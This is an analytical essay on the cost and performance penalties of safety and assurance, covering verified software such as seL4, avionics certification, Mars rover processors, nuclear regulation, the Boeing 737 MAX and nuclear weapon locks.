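The NSA bought high assurance when it needed to connect its separate networks. It sponsored LOCK, a secure system intended to earn an A1 rating, and the Standard Mail Guard, a product built on LOCK that passed email between classified and less classified networks. Smith, who worked on both, reports that LOCK's security core took 211,000 hours of labour, or about 105 person-years at 2,000 hours per year.

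The developers completed their proofs and tests but never finished the A1 evaluation, which they had expected the NSA to fund. The agency was willing to pay a lot for assurance but not for a certificate, and it adopted the product without one because the evidence had already convinced it. When the software proved hard to move to newer hardware, the agency declined to pay for the same work again. Even so, Smith heard that the Mail Guard was still in military command centres around 2007.

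The proofs also covered only some of the possible flaws. In a 90-day study of the Mail Guard, ordinary testers found far more flaws than the assurance team. Smith argues that formal methods find the faults they are designed to find, but that practical systems have many properties nobody can specify formally. Roger Schell, who had helped create the Orange Book, told Smith that the figures looked nothing like those of other A1 projects and that LOCK must have followed the process incorrectly. Smith disagrees and notes that Schell had no documents to support the comparison.

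### What the seL4 proof establishes

Under the Orange Book, even an A1 evaluation required proof only of the design, so programmers could still make mistakes when they turned it into code. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, extended the proof to the code itself for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is an operating-system core reduced to essentials such as memory, scheduling and communication between programs. The core has full control of the machine, so any bug in it can affect everything that runs there. Keeping it small leaves less code in which bugs can go unnoticed.

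The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what it should do, a detailed design, and the C code. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the design does nothing the specification forbids and that the code does nothing the design forbids. The code therefore does only what the specification allows, for every input and not just those a test would check.

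For example, the chip's interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is pending. Most of the code checked for this value, but one line checked for a different one. That line could behave in a way the design didn't allow, so the proof couldn't be completed until somebody fixed it. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects had found only 16 of them before verification of the code began in earnest.

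The seL4 proof rules out several common causes of attacks, including the overflows behind many memory-corruption exploits, but it does not show that the kernel is secure in every sense. *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (Klein) explains that the original proof assumed the hardware, start-up code, assembly code, and compiler were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that checking the machine instructions against the C code removed the assumption about the compiler. It also reports a proof that a correctly configured system prevents programs from changing or leaking data without permission. A processor flaw, such as those behind Spectre, could still break the guarantee.

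The seL4 kernel's formal proof extends to its code, which is stronger evidence than the highest Common Criteria grade, EAL7, requires. According to the seL4 project, EAL7 demands formal proof down to the design but only an informal argument that the code matches it. The proof doesn't earn a certificate by itself, because evaluators also examine matters such as testing and product support.

### The cost of a verified line

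seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C in 2009, of which the team had verified 7,500. The proof took 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages, and the whole project took about 25 person-years. Estimates of the cost per line vary widely:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| Klein | All 25 person-years, including tools and abandoned work | $700 |
| Klein | The 12 person-years spent on the kernel's own proof | Under $350 |
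| Klein and colleagues | 22.7 person-years for the kernel, its proof and the tools | $362 |
| Klein and colleagues | A repeat for a new kernel, estimated at 8 person-years | $127 |

Most of the gap between $700 and $362 a line comes from different labour costs. Over 8,700 lines, the higher figure implies about $244,000 per person-year and the lower about $139,000. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, puts the cost at under $400 a line excluding one-off investments, although the team's own $362 includes nine person-years of work on tools and other groundwork. Toby Murray, another member of the team, recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source on effort.

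Whether $362 a line is a large penalty depends on the alternative. Green Hills, which sells a high-assurance kernel, estimated the full cost of its product, including certification, at about $1,000 a line, nearly three times as much as seL4. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certification covers more than verification. Heiser also compares seL4 with Pistachio, an unverified kernel that a similar university team had built for a third to a half of the cost. On that comparison, verification appears to have added 100 to 200 percent, minus whatever Pistachio's users later spent on finding bugs. Ordinary software for embedded devices costs $20 to $40 a line by one estimate, which would make seL4 nine to eighteen times as expensive.

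Customers who already pay for high assurance could therefore save money by switching to a proof, but most software companies would pay far more than they do now. Klein accepts that the method doesn't suit "casual software development". seL4 also doesn't show that a company would pay the difference, since NICTA's money came largely from the Australian government.

The penalty also recurs whenever the software changes. Local improvements to seL4 took little effort to verify again, but one new communication feature affecting less than 5 percent of the code invalidated assumptions throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. A company that revises its product every month would spend far more on verification than one that leaves it unchanged for a decade. But the seL4 team no longer had to fix programming errors in the verified code.

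### A small penalty in speed

Verification once made systems slow as well as expensive. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, simplified their kernel to make a proof possible, and it ran about ten times slower as a result. Verisoft, a later German project that verified a whole stack of hardware and software, accepted a kernel that ran about a hundred times slower.

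The seL4 team aimed to stay within 10 percent of the speed of earlier kernels in the same family. Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so the team counted the processor cycles that the kernel needs to deliver one:

| Kernel | Cycles per message |
|---|---|
| OKL4 2.1, an unverified relative | 206 |
| seL4 before verification of its fast message code | 224 |
| seL4 after the proof exposed errors in that code | 259 |
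| seL4 after further tuning, verified | 227 |
| The fastest unverified version of seL4 | 188 |

The verified kernel delivered messages 10 percent slower than its relative and 21 percent slower than its own fastest version. Delivery time rose from 224 to 259 cycles partly because the unverified code had left out checks that it needed. The slowdown applies only to message delivery, so a program that spends 5 percent of its time on messages would take only 0.5 percent longer to run if delivery became 10 percent slower.

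The penalty was larger for machines that must respond within a fixed time. The team could guarantee a response to an interrupt within 481 microseconds, and estimated that a similar kernel that didn't need to be verified could respond within about 60. The team accepted the delay because a faster response would require the kernel to pause in the middle of complex operations, and proving that every pause is safe would be hard and expensive.

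Developers can also trade speed for a proof that takes less work. Heiser describes Cogent, a programming language that automatically generates C code and a proof that the code is correct. Verifying two functions of a file system written in Cogent took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The Cogent file systems matched the throughput of ordinary ones but used about twice as much processor time.

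### Verifying only the part that matters

An organization can avoid most of the penalty by verifying a small part of a system and using it to contain the rest. Klein illustrates this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two classified networks, so that an analyst could do without a second computer. The device runs copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of code, and its security doesn't depend on them because they are assumed to be hostile. A program of about 2,000 lines connects a fresh copy to one network and destroys it before connecting another copy to the other. Only that program and seL4 need to be trustworthy.

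At $350 a line, verifying a million lines would cost $350 million, and probably more, because effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size, according to Heiser. Verifying about 10,000 lines would cost $3.5 million. This saving is available only when a small program can enforce the requirement. A small program can keep two networks apart, for example, but it can't ensure that a large program such as Linux gives correct answers.

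### Who uses verified software

Verified software has since spread, mostly where the critical part is small or a mistake would have serious consequences. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme that put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers who already controlled one part of the helicopter's software couldn't break into the parts that flew it. A government has a clear motive to pay for this because an enemy could turn a hijacked military aircraft against its owner.

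CompCert, a verified compiler, appeals to makers of safety-critical equipment because a compiler error can introduce faults into correct code. Researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with millions of random programs and found errors in all of them, but none in CompCert's verified parts that produced wrong code. Code compiled with CompCert runs somewhat slower than code from the best ordinary compilers. Many makers of flight software avoid aggressive optimization anyway, so they lose little speed by using it.

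Firefox and Chrome use verified code for some of their cryptography. These routines are short, their mathematical specifications rarely change, and an error could expose the data of millions of people. Amazon's cloud business has verified cryptographic code for its own processors and the software that decides whether to allow each customer request. Engineers can optimize more boldly when they can use a proof to check for mistakes, and Amazon reported that both new versions were faster than the old ones.

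Amazon and the browser makers paid for specialists and development time, but they didn't have to ship a slower product. Google similarly adopted memory-safety checks once their overhead had become small. These cases show that commercial companies will pay for proofs that also improve speed or reliability, but not how much they would pay for security alone.

### Proofs written by AI

People wrote almost all of seL4's proof by hand, with more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C, so AI that can write proofs could reduce the largest part of the work. In September 2025, a group that included the physicist Max Tegmark tested whether language models could write programs to meet more than 12,000 formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but only 27 percent of those in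 Lean, where the author must supply more of the argument. Most of the programs were far smaller than a kernel.

A proof in mathematics is a later sign of how quickly this ability has grown. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, 85 times the length of the original seL4 proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year, writing it would have taken about 1,700 person-years. Line counts exaggerate the achievement, because a version released five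 days later, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had only 76,000 lines. Even that version would have taken the seL4 team almost eight person-years.

Software is harder to verify than mathematics in one respect, because somebody has to write a new specification for each program and decide whether it describes what users need. Mathematicians, by contrast, have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century. If a specification omits a requirement, a correct proof won't reveal the omission. People must also judge the assumptions about hardware, which further proofs can't remove.

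Cheaper proofs don't necessarily shrink the penalty as a percentage, because AI makes unverified software cheaper too. Suppose a program costs $100,000 to write and another $200,000 to verify. If AI cuts both costs by 90 percent, the verified program still costs three times as much as the unverified one, although the difference has fallen from $200,000 to $20,000. A company with a fixed budget may be able to afford the proof, but one that competes on price still faces the same ratio. The ratio falls only if AI cuts the cost of verification by a larger percentage than the cost of programming.

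Maintenance will be the hardest test for AI. If AI can repair a proof overnight after a change like the one that took the seL4 team a person-year to re-verify, companies that update their software every week could start to use verification. So far, the delay has mostly confined verification to small programs that seldom change. Faster proof repair would not help a product like the secure military email system, because its users objected to the rules themselves.

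## Safety certification in aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear power

The Orange Book was written in the hope that customers would ask for strong evidence of security, but few did. Aviation regulators don't depend on customer demand. An airliner can't carry passengers until an authority certifies it, and its maker must supply evidence that the software is safe. Nuclear regulators have similar power over reactors. The resulting performance penalties mainly show what governments and voters will accept, but there is also some evidence of what manufacturers would do without the rules, and of what one did to avoid a penalty.

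### Levels A to E

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, dates from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to comply with its regulations, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) advises applicants to satisfy every objective that the standard lists for their software. The number of objectives depends on the software's level. Engineers work out what a failure could do to the aircraft, and the worst effect sets the level. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, lists these requirements:

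| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may be unable to land safely | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: a few people may die or suffer serious injuries | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: discomfort and possible injuries | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

A catastrophic failure should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Software certification therefore relies on evidence about how people designed, wrote and checked the software.

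Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but its testing is much more demanding. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, tests at level D must cover every requirement. At level C they must also run every statement in the program, and at level B they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds a check that the machine code matches the source code, and a test called modified condition/decision coverage. This test must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*.

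Suppose a warning should sound if the aircraft is low and either its landing gear or its flaps are up. Four tests are enough for level A:

| Aircraft low? | Gear up? | Flaps up? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| No | Yes | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

The top two rows differ only in the aircraft's height, so height matters. Comparing the first row with the third shows that the gear matters, and comparing the last two rows shows the same for the flaps. Level B would need only two tests, one with the warning and one without. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests at level A, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. Engineers also have to explain any code their tests never reach.

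### What the evidence costs

Estimates of the added cost depend on what people compare the certified software with. Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, reports that DO-178B raised software certification costs by 20 to 40 percent and warns that its successor, DO-178C, can cost even more.

Figures for programmers' output imply a much larger gap. In the industry's experience, one person produces 3 to 12 lines of finished code a day at level A and 25 to 64 at level D, so a line at level A takes roughly five to eight times as much labour. The standard accounts for only part of the difference, because flight controls are also harder to write than software that can't endanger anyone. Experienced teams write only about 16 lines a day even on important software that no lives depend on.

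One Brazilian company recorded the hours it spent developing a level A fly-by-wire system, in which software carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Between 2013 and 2017, the project took 270,560 hours to produce about 170,000 lines, or 1.6 hours a line. That is less than a third of the time per line for seL4's verified code. The project took 54 months instead of the planned 31. The company's engineers suspected that their planning formula had left out much of the certification work, since 43 of the 71 certification objectives concern verification.

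None of these figures comes from writing the same program both with and without the standard. An increase of 20 to 40 percent is plausible for a company that already works carefully, but a company used to writing consumer software would probably face a much larger one.

### Idle processor cores

Certification can also prevent an aircraft from using computing power it already carries. Most modern processors have several cores that can run different programs at the same time. The cores share memory and internal connections, so one program may have to wait for another.

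Suppose a flight-control program must finish within 10 milliseconds and takes 6 when it runs alone. With three other programs on the chip it usually takes 7, but an unlucky combination of waits could add 5 milliseconds, and it would miss its deadline. An aircraft maker has to show that the program is fast enough even in the worst case, though a phone's owner wouldn't notice such a rare delay. Aviation Today's *Interference Poses Biggest Challenge to Using Multicore Processors in Avionics* explains that these delays are hard to predict because unrelated programs can cause them in each other.

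The simplest way to make a multi-core processor's timing provable is to switch cores off. According to AFuzion's *CAST-32A and AC 20-193 for Avionics Multi-Core Processing*, some designs disable every core except one. On a four-core chip, that gives up three quarters of the processing capacity.

Dual-core processors reached ordinary personal computers in 2005. CAST's position paper *Multi-core Processors* (2016) set out the concerns of certification authorities from several continents, but it wasn't official policy. The FAA issued formal American guidance more than seven years later, in *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Under this guidance, applicants must find every channel through which programs could delay each other, verify their remedy for each, and show that the programs' combined demands never exceed what the chip can supply. The FAA prefers tests on the real chip in its final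 configuration, because the chip's internal design is proprietary and a simulation may not match it.

The guidance doesn't apply if all the software is at level D or E, and some level C systems can skip the analysis of interference. The guidance still leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once, because neither the industry nor the authorities know enough about it. Much of this penalty therefore comes from ignorance about timing, and it should shrink as engineers get better at measuring and controlling delays.

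### Two computers on Mars

NASA accepted a much slower processor in the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, than in Ingenuity, the small helicopter it carried. The rover used a RAD750, which its maker, BAE Systems, had hardened against radiation. The helicopter used a Snapdragon 801, a chip from mid-2010s smartphones. Its base station, a radio and computer inside the rover, used the same chip.

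| | Perseverance | Ingenuity |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | RAD750 | Snapdragon 801 |
| Speed | 133 MHz | Four cores at 2.36 GHz |
| Working memory | 128 MB | 1.55 GB (base station) |
| Simulated radiation errors per day | 13, all corrected | 4,313, uncorrected |
| Price of the processor | More than $200,000 | About $41 |
| Cost of the project | $2.7 billion | $85 million |

The speeds, memory sizes and error rates come from Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*. Gizmodo gives the RAD750's price and the cost of the rover, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *JPL* gives the cost of the helicopter. Evertiq's *Samsung Galaxy S5 carries astronomical Bill of Materials* reports the $41 figure, which analysts estimated by taking apart a Samsung phone. It doesn't include the cost of preparing the chip for space. In practice the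 difference in speed is even larger than the table suggests. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that the base station runs more than 100 times faster than the rover's main computers, whose design dates from 1997.

The difference in mission cost explains much of the contrast. A $200,000 processor pays for itself on a $2.7 billion rover if it reduces the chance of losing the mission by 1 in 13,500, but on the $85 million Ingenuity helicopter it would have to reduce that chance by 1 in 425. NASA also classed Ingenuity as a technology demonstration, which allowed its engineers to use parts unproven in space. The helicopter made 72 flights, although the engineers had expected at most five.

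The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the helicopter also needed the faster chip more. It had to process camera images many times a second to stay stable, whereas a rover can stop while it computes. NASA might have chosen the phone chip even for a more expensive helicopter.

The rover's slow computer also limited its driving. On long drives, the rover's estimate of its position could drift by more than 100 feet. It might then stop early because hazards could be nearby, and wait a day or more for people on Earth to send its position. The phone chip in the base station can work out the position in about two minutes by comparing the rover's photographs with a map made from orbit.

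JPL began using that phone chip for regular rover operations in February 2026. The chip calculates the rover's position more than once, restarting in between to clear its memory. The hardened computer accepts the position only if the answers match and pass several other tests. During trials on Mars, the system rejected two answers because they differed by one millimetre. The engineers traced such errors to about 25 damaged bits of memory and wrote software to avoid them.

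Nash and colleagues still leave critical real-time work to the RAD750. As with the small verified program that keeps two classified networks apart, a trustworthy component limits the harm a less trustworthy one can do. The arrangement gives the rover much of the phone chip's speed but requires a few repeated calculations, a slow data transfer and engineers' time. Repeating calculations catches errors caused by random radiation damage because the wrong answers are unlikely to match. It wouldn't catch a flaw in the method itself, which would produce the same wrong answer every time.

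### Why reactors became expensive

American nuclear plants became much more expensive to build in the 1970s, and the industry often blamed regulation. Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that between 1971 and 1978 the real cost of a kilowatt of capacity rose by 142 percent for nuclear plants and 68 percent for coal plants. Some of the nuclear increase therefore probably had causes that also affected coal plants, although coal plants faced new pollution rules too.

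Komanoff still considered safety regulation the main cause, and linked it to the industry's growth. If the number of reactors doubles, the risk from each must halve to keep the total risk constant. This resembles the rising curves in Owen Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions, in which maintaining the same level of safety requires a growing share of spending.

Later research attributes less of the increase to safety rules. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues broke down American construction costs item by item in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained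 only part of that. At recent plants, workers' output was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

The effects of regulation are hard to separate from other causes, because a rule can raise soft costs too. If inspectors demand a change after workers have poured the concrete, the accounts will show extra supervision and lower productivity. Comparisons between countries avoid this problem. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in many of them than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. Nuclear safety therefore doesn't make rising costs inevitable, although countries also differ in wages, in how strictly they regulate and in how often they build the same design.

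The US government has nevertheless targeted radiation rules. Those rules are based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. If a certain dose would cause cancer in 100 people out of a million, a hundredth of that dose would cause it in one. If so, no dose is completely safe, so regulators also require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. Critics argue that this leads companies to pay for tiny reductions that may not save anyone.

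In May 2025 President Trump stated in Executive Order 14300 that these models "lack sound scientific basis" and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider them. The order also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ended the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement at the Energy Department, which oversees its own laboratories and some experimental reactors. Both moves show that a government can lower the penalty it imposes without new accident data, because it gives more weight to cheap energy or less to small radiation doses.

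Relaxing safety regulation may save less than hoped. Suppose a reactor's cost has risen from $3 billion to $9 billion and regulation caused a third of the increase. Abolishing every rule behind that third would save $2 billion and leave the cost at $7 billion. Changing only the radiation limits would save less, because they are just one part of safety regulation.

### Spending more than the expected loss

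British law requires companies to spend more on safety than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can refuse a precaution only by proving that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

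Suppose a safeguard at a nuclear plant would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the plant's life. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. At a cost of £500,000, the safeguard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British test, the company might still have to install it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

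The courts have never fixed the ratio. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. At a factor of 10, the company in the example would have to spend up to £2 million. By comparison, the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model would usually spend no more than 37 percent of its own expected loss, and would not count losses to others.

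A rule like this makes the acceptable penalty depend on the danger, but it still starts from a price for each life. In practice, the amount spent to save a life varies widely between safety measures. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams et al., 1995) collected American estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls, and calculated the net cost of each per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 in 1993 dollars. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year.

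| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2.8 million |

Costs differed just as widely between regulators. The median cost was $23,000 for measures connected with the Federal Aviation Administration and $7.6 million for those connected with the Environmental Protection Agency, about 330 times as much. If American society had one price for safety, it would adopt measures up to that price in every field and reject more expensive ones.

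The spread partly reflects what Tengs and colleagues counted. Their list included measures that agencies had only considered, and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that many of the expensive environmental rules had never taken effect. If a rule costing $1 billion per life-year was rejected, that is evidence that someone refused to pay that much. Tengs and colleagues also counted only lives saved, leaving out other benefits of pollution control, such as preventing illness.

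Even so, the measures that people did adopt differed widely in cost-effectiveness. In a companion study, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tengs and Graham examined 185 measures on which the country was spending about $21.4 billion a year. These prevented 56,700 deaths a year, and spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have prevented another 60,200. A large penalty accepted in one field is therefore a poor guide to what people will accept in another, even when both penalties save lives.

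### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is the main counterexample to the idea that safety-critical industries willingly pay for safety. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011, after its rival Airbus offered a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to switch to the new one after a short course on a computer, because simulator sessions would have cost more and taken pilots away from work.

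Boeing agreed in a contract to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020). On an order of 200 aircraft, that would come to $200 million. Avoiding the requirement was probably worth more than that to Boeing, since easy training also made other airlines less likely to choose Airbus.

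The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing later gave the software more power and allowed it to operate at lower speeds, but it still relied on only one of the two available sensors at a time. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. The system of levels depends on such judgements, so a company that underestimates the effects of a failure will also collect too little evidence.

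In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. The group believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. By November 2016 the two pilots knew that it could also operate at low speeds, including around take-off and landing, but they didn't correct the group. The group's 2017 report didn't mention MCAS, and neither did most of the pilots' manuals and training materials. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the wider operating range, but the training group didn't know about it. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

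Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA required simulator training after all, along with software that compares both sensors. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle the criminal charge, most of it as compensation to airlines, and its direct costs passed $20 billion. A judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025, after prosecutors reached a new agreement with the company.

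The $20 billion would have paid for the Southwest discount on 20,000 aircraft, about four times the number of MAXs that airlines had ordered before the grounding. Avoiding the training was a bad bargain in hindsight, but it may not have looked like one beforehand. Potential liability deters a company only to the extent that its managers believe an accident could happen. If managers had put the chance of such a disaster at 1 percent, the expected loss would have been $200 million, the same as the discount on 200 aircraft.

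The case also shows a weakness in certification. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the work and nearly all the information. It could impose a penalty only for risks it knew about, so Boeing had a reason to hide this one. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that tightened supervision of manufacturers' employees who work on the FAA's behalf and required companies to disclose more about critical systems.

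### What firms would do without the rule

*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a NASA survey of 300 developers, managers and certification specialists in the aviation industry who worked with DO-178B. Respondents rated the cost of several of the standard's practices and said how much effort their company would devote to each if the standard didn't require it.

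| Practice | Called the cost substantial or worse | Would do as much or almost as much without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Modified condition/decision coverage (level A) | 75% | 24% |
| Proving that software tools are reliable | 40% | Less than 37% |
| Having a second person check the work | 48% | 59% |
| Tracing each requirement through to the tests | 55% | 66% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |

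Companies would apparently keep most of the practices that help them run a project. Tracing requirements was expensive, but it helped engineers see what they had to retest after a change, and 87 percent of respondents considered it valuable. Like Google's memory-safety checks, tracing has benefits that offset at least part of the burden it imposes.

The most demanding level A test offers a company less, since about 71 percent of respondents said it never or rarely found errors. But of the 116 people who had found errors with it, 21 said that some were safety-critical, and one respondent said these rare errors were the hardest to find. A test that occasionally prevents a crash may be worth its cost to passengers, even if it looks wasteful to a manager who has never seen it succeed. Only 10 percent of respondents said their companies would drop the test completely, while 61 percent said they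 would do substantially less of it.

These answers describe what people expected their companies to do, which is weaker evidence than what companies actually choose. Hayhurst and colleagues couldn't draw a random sample, and most respondents were engineers, who may value careful work more than the executives who set budgets. They also worked in an industry where every competitor followed the standard. A company that expects to keep 90 percent of its testing might cut much more once a rival had cut half and offered a lower price. The survey suggests that firms would pay for much of their routine assurance without being required to, but not for most of the extra evidence at level A.

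Manufacturers keep producing that extra evidence partly because the rules apply to all of them. If certification adds $2 million to the cost of every airliner, they can pass much of it on to airlines without losing sales to each other. Jan Leike's argument for common standards in AI relies on the same effect. The effect holds only if regulators in different countries have similar rules. European and American authorities accept much of each other's certification work, so Airbus and Boeing can't gain much by choosing the more lenient authority.

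Accidents renew support for the rules. Congress tightened aircraft certification less than two years after the second MAX crash, and American regulators imposed many new requirements on reactors after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Support can fade when protection works and long periods pass without an accident. When the government began to loosen radiation rules in 2025, most Americans were too young to remember Three Mile Island. Liability also pushes companies to maintain safety between accidents, but less so in nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what operators must pay after a disaster.

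A shared rule also protects companies only from competitors who are subject to it. Airlines lose few passengers to less regulated alternatives, because anyone who wants to cross an ocean quickly has to use a certified aircraft. But a utility that finds a reactor too expensive can build a gas plant, which doesn't need a nuclear licence. This may be one reason why the nuclear penalty has attracted more political opposition than the one in aviation.

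## Safety and control devices on nuclear weapons

Armed forces have less room for caution with nuclear weapons than aviation regulators have with airliners. Grounding a doubtful airliner costs the airline only money, whereas armed forces also fear that a weapon will fail in war. The US Air Force and Navy served under the same president and got their warheads from the same laboratories, but they often balanced caution against this risk differently.

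### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, which weapon designers call the always/never problem. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, describes its task as meeting both requirements. They conflict because a lock that stops a thief also stops a loyal crew that hasn't received the code.

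In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a faulty component causing a nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. These limits appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell. The panel warned that nobody could fully confirm such figures, and aircraft certifiers have the same difficulty.

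The limits did not cover a more likely accident, in which plutonium spreads without a nuclear blast. A warhead contains ordinary explosive as well as plutonium, and a fire or crash can set off the explosive and spread toxic plutonium downwind. In 1990 the government still had no numerical standard for this kind of accident.

### The locks Kennedy ordered

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe, some on allied aircraft and missiles. Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic person might try to fire one. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending the allies weapons until there were plans to fit them with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right number.

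The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were unenthusiastic about the devices. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they thought the weapons in Europe were already safe enough for their purpose. Engineers had first called the devices "prescribed action links". The name became "permissive action links" as a concession to the Chiefs, because officials hoped it would sound less restrictive.

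Kennedy ordered the locks anyway, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had offered him five options. The smallest cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered American as well as allied forces and would cost about $23 million by August 1964. That was less than 0.05 percent of a year's defence spending, so money can't explain the resistance.

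The military worried about readiness, and how much the locks would reduce it depended on who held the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that the locks would not make the weapons themselves less reliable, but that a locked weapon would be useless if the code never arrived. If the American officer guarding the weapon kept the code, the weapon would be as ready as before, but the lock would do nothing to stop that officer. Keeping the code at a distant headquarters would protect against more, but an attack on the headquarters' communications could then disable weapons that were otherwise intact.

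### The code on the Minuteman panel

Kennedy's order covered weapons assigned to NATO, not the Minuteman missiles that the Air Force was installing in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on the Minuteman missiles until engineers had reported on whether locks were feasible.

Minuteman launch centres had a panel with an eight-digit code. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about delaying an ordered launch than about an unauthorized one. The Air Force later told Congress that such a code "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

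Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. In the 1973 edition, the switches are at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and Blair reports that the launch checklist has no step for entering an unlock code. The 1978 checklist includes that step. Without this difference, the zeros could have been just a resting position, which the 1978 edition also specifies. Blair also quotes an official history from 1977, in which the Strategic Air Command, then in charge of the missiles, planned to remove the code from the launch centres and so end their "independent launch capability". On that evidence, crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to launch, whatever the code was.

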